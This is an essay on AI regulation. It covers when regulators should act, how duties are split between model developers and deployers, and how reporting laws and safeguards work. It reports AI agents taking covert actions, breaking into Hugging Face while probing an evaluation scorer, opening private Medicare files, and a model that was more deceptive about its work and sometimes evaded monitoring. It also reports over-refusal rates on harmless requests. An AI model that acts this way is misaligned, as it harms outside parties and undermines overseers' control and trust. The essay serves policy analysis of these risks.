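To see how much the difference between these readings matters, suppose a company gives its agents a million tasks a year, and they take covert actions as often as o3 did in the tests. The company could also use a monitor that catches 95% of covert actions.

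| | No monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No anti-scheming training | 130,000 covert actions | 6,500 missed |
| Anti-scheming training | 4,000 covert actions | 200 missed |

Training reduces the number of covert actions more than the monitor does, and the two work best together. Having 200 covert actions a year may be tolerable if most are minor, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, but it is far too many if one of them could cause a disaster. The real number could be higher than 200, because the covert actions that remain after training may be the hardest for a monitor to catch.

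AISI warns that outside defences such as sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. In December 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI had also told the models to break in, so the test did not measure whether they obey limits. The results do suggest that a model that ignored its limits could now do more damage and get past stronger barriers.

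The first reading is right that an open model's refusals can't be the main defence against someone prepared to retrain it, and that no developer should currently release a powerful agent relying on its training alone. But the evidence doesn't support spending less on training. An agent inclined to stay within its limits will try to get around its sandbox much less, and the anti-scheming results suggest that training can bring models closer to this.

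Better tests would help settle how much developers can rely on safety training. Outsiders could write new scenarios after a model's training ends, run them with the filters on and then off, and publish both failure rates. The failure rate without filters would be especially important for any model whose weights might be published or stolen.

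## Whether regulators can wait for harm to appear

Even with better tests, a regulator has to decide when to act. It can punish harmful conduct and tighten the rules after something has gone wrong, or it can restrict an AI system in advance because it expects harm. Supporters of both approaches agree that nobody can test a general-purpose system for every task and setting. Some conclude that regulators should concentrate on what systems do in use, and others that regulators need to act before a system is finished.

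### Judging what a system has done

Governments don't imprison people just because they are capable of crime, and Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, wants to treat AI the same way. Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a certifier can't predict what an agent will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. He would keep testing before release as a baseline but put most of the effort into continuous, independent assessment of how systems behave in the real world. Anything illegal for a human would be illegal for an AI, and regulation would go no further than that. Duties would increase with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, and companies that disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get some legal protection.

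The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because people must pass tests before they may drive or practise medicine, two of Stoica's own examples of well-regulated activities. Unlike a person, an AI system can also be copied thousands of times in an afternoon. Stoica has a financial interest in how strictly governments control AI, since he co-founded the technology companies Databricks, Anyscale and Arena.

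In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they think restrictions on releasing models need an unusually strong justification. They were replying to Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people because of harm that hasn't been demonstrated.
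- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more extraordinary an intervention is, the better the justification it needs, especially if the government could reduce the risk in a less restrictive way, such as by strengthening downstream defences. Voluntary testing before release is a fairly mild measure, while requiring a government licence for each new model would be much more extraordinary.

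Kapoor and Narayanan support their position by citing earlier attempts to control dangerous information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it to hide their messages, but later dropped the restrictions. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

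These cases show that governments can restrict too much, but they don't show how often this happens. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention dynamite, which terrorists used so widely that the US government expanded surveillance, and they don't claim that the expansion was a mistake.

### What a few months' delay can buy

Restrictions on AI may also not last. Nuclear non-proliferation works partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent obstacle for AI, since the main techniques are well known and open-weight models are "only months behind" the best closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at four months. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber abilities.

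The value of a short delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose a new hacking ability would let criminals cause $30 million of damage a month, and a restriction keeps it from them for four months. That prevents $120 million of damage. If software companies use that time to fix the flaws behind 60% of the attacks, the damage afterwards is $12 million a month. This prevents another $216 million over the following year, nearly twice as much as the delay itself.

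Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders this time. They object to relying on restrictions permanently, because the government would have to keep extending them, first to open-weight models and then perhaps to ordinary customers' access. They also admit that the preparation won't happen automatically. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended, and the US government has done little to help them.

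The lag matters less for an accident at the company with the most capable model, because the harm could occur before any open model caught up. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect very fast progress. It predicts that corporate AI will become dangerous well before open models do, and would therefore concentrate on regulating the companies. Open models that reached the same level a few months later would still be a problem.

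### The case for acting earlier

Regulators cannot undo some harms after they occur. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that misaligned AI could have irreversible consequences. The think tank considers testing before release necessary but insufficient, partly because new tools or further training can add dangerous abilities afterwards. Someone could also steal a dangerous model that a company decides not to release, or leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

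The Centre wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts. Such guarantees are difficult to give because developers learn much of what a model can do only by training it. A ban on a kind of system, such as agents that make long-term plans, would be easier to apply in advance than a requirement to prove that a particular model will be safe.

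Competition is another reason to act early. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. According to the Centre, engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried it would make the car look overcautious compared with competitors' vehicles.

AI companies sometimes pause training voluntarily. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared standards that would require every company to prove it had adequate safeguards before its models exceeded set capability levels. They did not specify who would enforce the standards.

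OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This is evidence that a leading developer finds it hard to be cautious alone, but a company of OpenAI's size can also afford compliance more easily than a start-up. Stoica worries that heavy rules would protect established companies and slow the United States down while other countries advanced.

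In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) argues that an advanced AI could also do damage before release, while its developer is still training or testing it. A faulty brake line, by contrast, endangers the public only when the car is on the road. Korzekwa warns against waiting for signs of danger, because a system might learn, with little warning, to seek power and hide its actions.

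His examples were mostly of systems fooling a test. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to do so. This example supports the claim that tests can mislead, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI would escape from a test, which in 2023 was largely a prediction.

### Acting on an uncertain danger

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the question. They contrast it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from not knowing how events will unfold. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40%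 or more. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that even if the distinction holds, the uncertainty about AI is more like the uncertainty about nuclear war.

The AI Futures Project's stronger objection is that being very unsure about a danger doesn't justify acting as if it were absent. Its example is early March 2020, when some people expected a Covid pandemic because cases were growing quickly, while others thought the prediction relied on too many unproven assumptions. The example somewhat favors the project's argument because it was chosen with knowledge of how things turned out. The project also mentions the Halley's Comet scare of 1910, when the feared disaster never came.

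Covid illustrates why it matters how a harm grows. A biased hiring tool might wrongly reject 10 people a day, while an attack that starts on one computer might double its reach every four days.

| Time before anyone notices | People wrongly rejected | Computers affected |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 280 | 128 |
| 84 days | 840 | About 2.1 million |

After four weeks, the attack still looks less harmful than the hiring tool. A regulator who waited until the attack looked more harmful would have little time left to stop it.

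### Misuse and loss of control

The case for waiting is stronger for misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, than for loss of control, where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what their AI does. Parties other than the developer can respond to misuse. For example, police can arrest a fraudster, and email filters can block scams whether a person or an AI wrote them. But when an AI acts against its developer's wishes, the developer may be the only one able to stop it. A rule that restricts the developer then lacks the second mark of an extraordinary intervention, because the developer is the party most directly responsible for the risk.

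In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight AI properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as deception, self-preservation and self-replication. They judged whether each study measured what it claimed to and covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

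Loss of control was judged "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven mostly positive assessments, but researchers had often steered the models towards deceiving. Two studies of self-copying had opposite results. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, but more generous scoring reversed that result.

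The review covers studies of models available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the incidents of summer 2026. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. But none of the studies did well at showing that its findings would carry over to real use, so the weak verdict is partly due to poor tests.

Better evidence may be impossible to obtain safely. A responsible researcher can't let a dangerous model try to spread across the real internet, so a regulator who insists on realistic proof may get it only from an accident. Uuk and colleagues add that the worst incidents could be impossible to detect, trace or recover from, so monitoring after release wouldn't be enough. They recommend sustained investment in evaluation, without diverting attention from risks that have stronger evidence.

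### Two incidents in 2026

In the first incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes an unreleased model reaching external systems during internal testing. Korzekwa's prediction came true in a limited form, because an unreleased model harmed another company.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

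A rule that applies only from deployment would miss such an attack, but Stoica's principle could cover it because breaking into a company's computers is illegal for a human.

The incident is also poor evidence that agents will try to take power from people. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents went beyond what OpenAI intended, but OpenAI could still contain them.

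OpenAI then did much of what people who favor responding after harm appears would hope for. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and expanded its monitoring. The monitoring system is now meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security breach is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored activity. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI made them after another company had been harmed.

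The second incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. Depending on when in August it found out, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the incident and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

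A faster reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have needed better monitoring in June, before it had any harm to respond to. The Australian government could not have investigated or warned anyone in the meantime, because it didn't know that an agent had opened the files.

### What companies have to report

Incident reporting gives regulators some of the evidence they would need to wait safely. Narayanan and Kapoor support it, and so does the AI Futures Project. Current laws differ in what they cover and how quickly companies must report.

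| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | The state | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

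California also requires a developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will have their own reporting duties once the EU's high-risk rules apply.

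Many incidents could still go unreported. The reporting rule in California's SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The rule also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent opening private health files would probably not qualify. The Hugging Face attack might not either, unless investigators found this kind of deception.

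An AI-led break-in could fall under the EU Code's five-day deadline. It is less clear whether EU law covers a model that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the California and EU laws. It applies its risk processes to external releases and "in some cases internally", where a model might circumvent oversight.

None of these deadlines helps until somebody discovers the incident. If OpenAI had learned of the Medicare access on 31 August, it could have waited 10 days and still met a 15-day deadline. The laws also direct reports to their own authorities and don't require a developer to tell a foreign health service that an agent has opened its files. Because California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, other companies with the same weakness may not hear about the incident.

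A broader law could require developers to report near misses, such as an agent that tried to leave its test environment and failed. Regulators could then learn from them before anyone was harmed. Developers would need a clear definition of a near miss, though, because a company running millions of tests could otherwise bury a serious warning under thousands of trivial reports.

### Making the case before training continues

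A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases for decisions about developing a model as well as deploying it.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI harder to assess than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

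卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI guidelines under which a training team would have to support each of its safety claims with tests. The team might claim, for example, that its agents can't reach the internet, that monitors would catch them if they tried, and that earlier versions rarely tried. Another employee would then look for gaps and write a dissenting report, which the team would have to answer. Each senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody responded in time to a priority alert. After a serious incident, OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings.

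The proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show why it may continue, whereas under a response-based rule someone has to show that a system caused harm. If a legislature made the proposal compulsory, the rule would be precautionary, but it would have gone through the normal process and would restrict the company creating the risk. By Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, such a rule would be far less extraordinary than an emergency ban on open-weight models.

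Executives of the company that wanted to finish the training run would hold the veto. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. A hiring tool that behaved well in training could still harm applicants later, so a safety case for training wouldn't replace checks on use.

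OpenAI has since put parts of the plan into practice. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says that it has introduced safety cases and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It has also signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they won't get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information.

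Checks before release can find real problems. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* cites an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that, in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI withheld the model, so customers were never exposed to these faults, although nobody knows how many others the tests missed.

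### When waiting is reasonable

Waiting for harm to appear is safer for a regulator when the harm is reversible, somebody will detect it quickly, investigators can establish its cause, and the responsible party can pay for it. Liability is a weak deterrent without the last two conditions.

| Harm | Reversible? | Detected quickly? | Clear cause? | Able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Partly | If the employer tracks results | Often, with good records | Usually |
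| The Hugging Face attack | Partly, since stolen data can't be recalled | Yes | Yes, after an investigation | Yes |
| The Medicare access | No, if the files were private | No | Yes, once found | Yes |
| An epidemic started with AI's help | No | Perhaps not | Difficult to prove | No |

A regulator could reasonably let employers try a new hiring tool if they had to record whom it rejected and could reconsider those people within a few weeks. The same approach would be reckless for a model that might help someone start an epidemic. The Medicare case is in between. The developer is known and solvent, but compensation can't make private information private again, and for weeks nobody knew there was anything to investigate.

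Regulators can make waiting for harm more workable by requiring developers to keep tamper-proof records of what their agents do, report incidents to the people affected, and carry insurance. But developers have to keep the records from the start and buy the insurance before an accident, so even this approach needs some rules in advance.

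## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

When one company develops a model and another builds a product on it or uses it at work, a legislature can require either company or both to run the tests, keep the records and pay for the insurance.

Economists who study law often start with the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea for accidents. Costs include both money and the useful things that people can no longer do. The least-cost avoider isn't always the party most to blame.

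### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

A model might often misread European dates, taking 4/11 to mean 11 April, after two hundred companies have built products on it, including appointment systems and payroll software. The developer would be the least-cost avoider because it could correct the fault with $300,000 of further training. Writing separate software to catch the mistake would cost each company $10,000, or $2 million in total, and some companies would never notice the problem.

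Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' letters, which it does well. Busy staff then start asking it which emergency patients can safely wait, a task nobody has tested it on. The hospital is the least-cost avoider here, because it could stop this use with a clear rule and a change to its software settings, for perhaps $5,000. The developer would have to find this use among millions of conversations, or train the model to refuse all questions about medical urgency. A model trained that way would also refuse to tell a worried parent to call an ambulance.

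But the hospital can act only if it knows what the tests covered. The developer can share that information for almost nothing, so the cheapest solution requires the developer to disclose it and the hospital to act on it. Legislators also have to estimate each party's costs, and each party has a reason to exaggerate its own.

The two companies could instead divide the work by contract, whatever the law requires. That is difficult if neither can be sure the other will do its part.

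### How a weak standard can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine this problem with a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its model for a particular field. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
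3. The developer decides how much to invest in the model's performance and safety, or drops out.
4. The specialist decides how much to add to each, or drops out. If either company drops out, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, the companies choose only a level of safety. Let β₀ be the safety the developer achieves and β₁ the safety of the finished product. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue, r is the revenue for each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the companies' costs:

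developer's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Because the costs are squared, each further improvement is more expensive than the last.

If r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 without regulation, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. The specialist would add 0.25 however much the developer contributed. If the developer contributed nothing, safety would fall to 0.25 and the developer would lose half its revenue, so it has a reason to contribute.

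A standard of 0.49 for the specialist alone removes most of the developer's reason to do safety work, because the specialist must meet it even if the developer contributes nothing. By doing none, the developer loses only 0.005 in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs. The specialist does all the work and earns almost nothing, but it is still slightly better off than if it dropped out.

The companies might expect this and renegotiate. In Laufer and colleagues' worked example, the companies choose the revenue split that maximizes their combined payoff. The developer then does some safety work but takes nearly 88% of the revenue, and the product still reaches only 0.49.

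| | No standard | 0.49 for the specialist, equal split | 0.49 for the specialist, new split | 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of revenue | 50% | 50% | 87.75% | 50% |
| Safety the developer achieves | 0.25 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.1875 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.25 |

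A standard is "weak" in this model if it is below the level the companies would have reached anyway. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any split of the revenue that gives each company a share, some weak standard for the specialist will reduce safety. With an equal split, the formulas above imply that any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 would reduce safety, and that the lowest of these would reduce it by about a quarter.

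A standard at or above the unregulated level can't backfire in this way. But a single standard may be strict for one field and weak for another. In an example with one developer and three specialists, a standard that applied only to the specialists reduced safety in two of the three fields and in total.

### Why standards for both can help both

The last column of the table shows both companies earning more under regulation than without it. They couldn't reach this result through a promise alone. If the developer raised the model's safety to 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25 (0.3125) than by adding the 0.5 it had promised (0.25). The developer would then earn 0.125, less than it earns without any agreement, so it wouldn't invest. A legal standard works as a commitment device because each company knows that the other has to do its part.

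The proofs cover only safety. For performance, Laufer and colleagues rely on computer simulations, whose results depend on how safety work and performance work affect each other's costs. If safety work makes performance cheaper to improve, standards for both companies lead them to invest in performance and exceed the safety standard. If it makes performance more expensive to improve, they invest less in performance. Suitable standards can therefore improve both safety and performance, but may not.

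Real markets may differ from the model in several ways:

- **Customers may not pay for safety.** Employers might not pay extra for a hiring tool that treats rejected applicants fairly. If no customer paid for safety, the companies in the simple game would provide none without regulation, and a weak standard couldn't reduce it.
- **Developers compete.** The model has only one developer. A real specialist could switch to a competitor if its supplier cut back on safety.
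- **Safety is hard to measure.** The model gives it a single number that the companies know and the regulator can enforce. A real specialist may not know how safe the model it buys is.
- **Other people bear the harm.** The payoffs include only the companies' revenue and costs, so a rule that benefits both companies isn't necessarily good for the public.

The model therefore shows one way regulation can fail, but not how often this happens. Illinois' rule on discriminatory effects, which applies to employers, could backfire this way only if developers already reduce bias voluntarily and the rule requires less than employers currently achieve.

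### What each side knows

Standards for both the developer and the deployer also require each to have evidence about its own part. The developer knows the model's general faults, and the deployer knows the setting. McDermid and colleagues want the deployer to use the developer's findings in its safety analysis, which starts from hazards, meaning situations that could hurt someone.

Engineers often look for hazards with a method called HAZOP, which uses short prompts to suggest how something could go wrong. A hospital could apply four of them to its summaries:

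| Prompt | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Omission | The summary leaves out an allergy |
| Commission | It includes an allergy the patient doesn't have |
| Too much | It gives ten times the correct dose |
| Other than | It describes a different patient |

Suppose the developer finds that the model leaves out an important fact in one of every 1,000 summaries. The hospital produces 50,000 summaries a year, so it should expect about 50 omissions. If a tenth of them concern allergies and pharmacists catch 80% of those, about one omitted allergy a year will go unnoticed. Making this estimate requires both the developer's error rate and the hospital's knowledge of its own operations.

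The developer's rate may also be wrong for this hospital. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive in France and then has to read German road signs. The developer should therefore describe the conditions in which it tested the model and warn customers when an update might change the results. The hospital should report mistakes to the developer, since other hospitals may have the same problem. Article 25 of the EU AI Act requires written agreements on some of this information for high-risk systems.

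McDermid and colleagues accept that nobody has a finished method for tracing a model's general faults to specific hazards. Engineers also do most safety analysis by hand, which would be far too slow to cover all the uses of a general-purpose model.

Knowledge is divided among regulators in the same way. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency can judge an AI system that plans a ship's voyage, but it has neither the powers nor the staff to examine risks outside shipping. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a national AI regulator should advise such agencies and handle dangers that span several sectors, such as a fault that stops the booking systems for trains, ships and planes at once. The specialist agencies would report any wider problems they found.

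### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme received it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards against serious cyber harm caused by people misusing the model or by the model acting without permission.

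| Safeguard | Who controls it | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals and respect for limits | OpenAI | New jailbreaks, and harmful projects split into innocent-looking requests |
| Filters that check conversations | OpenAI | Steps that a user spreads over several accounts or products |
| Restricted access to advanced hacking help | OpenAI approves users, and organisations supervise their own staff | Stolen accounts, and approved users who go beyond their agreed work |
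| Monitoring for unauthorised actions | OpenAI, though users can sometimes restart a paused task | Damage that happens before the monitor reacts, and actions whose purpose the model conceals |
| Account reviews and bans | OpenAI, with help from customers who identify their own users | People who open new accounts |

The filters first use a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biological, chemical or cyber risks, then a slower model to decide whether to block the answer. For some high-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside Astra. If these suggest that harmful text is coming, the service pauses the answer for another check.

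The access programme gives security professionals more help. Its Daybreak Blue level supports defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. Its Daybreak Red level offers specially trained models for authorised security testing, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. When OpenAI tested Astra on building demonstration attacks, it completed 2.4% of tasks under its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Vetting therefore has to prevent much of the misuse by approved users that refusals and filters would prevent for everyone else.

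The separate monitor for unauthorised actions checks the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation. Its coverage depends on how a customer connects to Astra. It doesn't cover Chat Completions, an OpenAI programming interface where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some requests through another interface, the Responses API, arrive with nothing to link them, so OpenAI can check each one but can't follow the whole task or automatically pause it. A deployer that doesn't know about these differences can therefore weaken its own protection through an ordinary technical choice.

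OpenAI controls most of the safeguards in the table, which makes sense for cyberattacks because it can detect patterns across customers and change the service for everyone. But these safeguards would probably miss the hospital's misuse, because its staff aren't trying to hurt anyone and a model that answers their question is doing what they asked. So the hospital still has to decide which tasks are suitable.

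### The case against layered duties

Layered safeguards have drawbacks. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra takes significant computing power, and warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including defending against hackers. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested the biological safeguards, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

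Legal duties would add paperwork for deployers, which may be reasonable for a hospital but wasteful for a shop that uses the same model to write product descriptions. Laufer and colleagues similarly argue that placing every safety requirement on specialists could burden small firms and slow adoption. The extra work is a good reason to match a deployer's duties to the harm it could cause, though it does little to justify exempting a hospital.

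Shared duties can also leave nobody clearly responsible. The hospital may assume that OpenAI's monitor will catch mistakes, while OpenAI assumes that a doctor will check the answers. After an accident, each can blame the other. A legislature can reduce this problem by assigning each task to a named party. The developer could be responsible for accurate test results and prompt warnings, and the hospital for showing that the whole arrangement is safe for its patients. Telling both to "take reasonable steps" would make the confusion that critics fear more likely.

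Safeguards that fail together are harder to fix. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if half of each safeguard's misses have a common cause that defeats all three, about 5% of attacks succeed, 50 times as many, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help.

AI safeguards can easily share a weakness. McDermid and colleagues warn that two apparently different models may have similar limitations if they learned from the same data, and they are especially doubtful about relying on one AI to check another. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk for biological misuse by training Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers. But its monitor for unauthorised actions relies partly on Astra's written reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning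 and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. A failure in Astra's training could therefore weaken the monitor too.

Despite these problems, giving all the duties to one party would be no safer. Safety engineers try to design systems so that no single fault can cause a hazard. If only the developer had duties, no deployer would have to check for a bad update, and if only deployers had them, many would lack the skill or access to find the model's faults.

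A few safeguards that work in different ways are better than many similar ones. The hospital could require a nurse to examine each patient before anyone changes that patient's place in the queue for a doctor. This would take staff time, and a tired nurse might just approve the model's answer. But the nurse can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, even if the developer and every automated check missed the danger.
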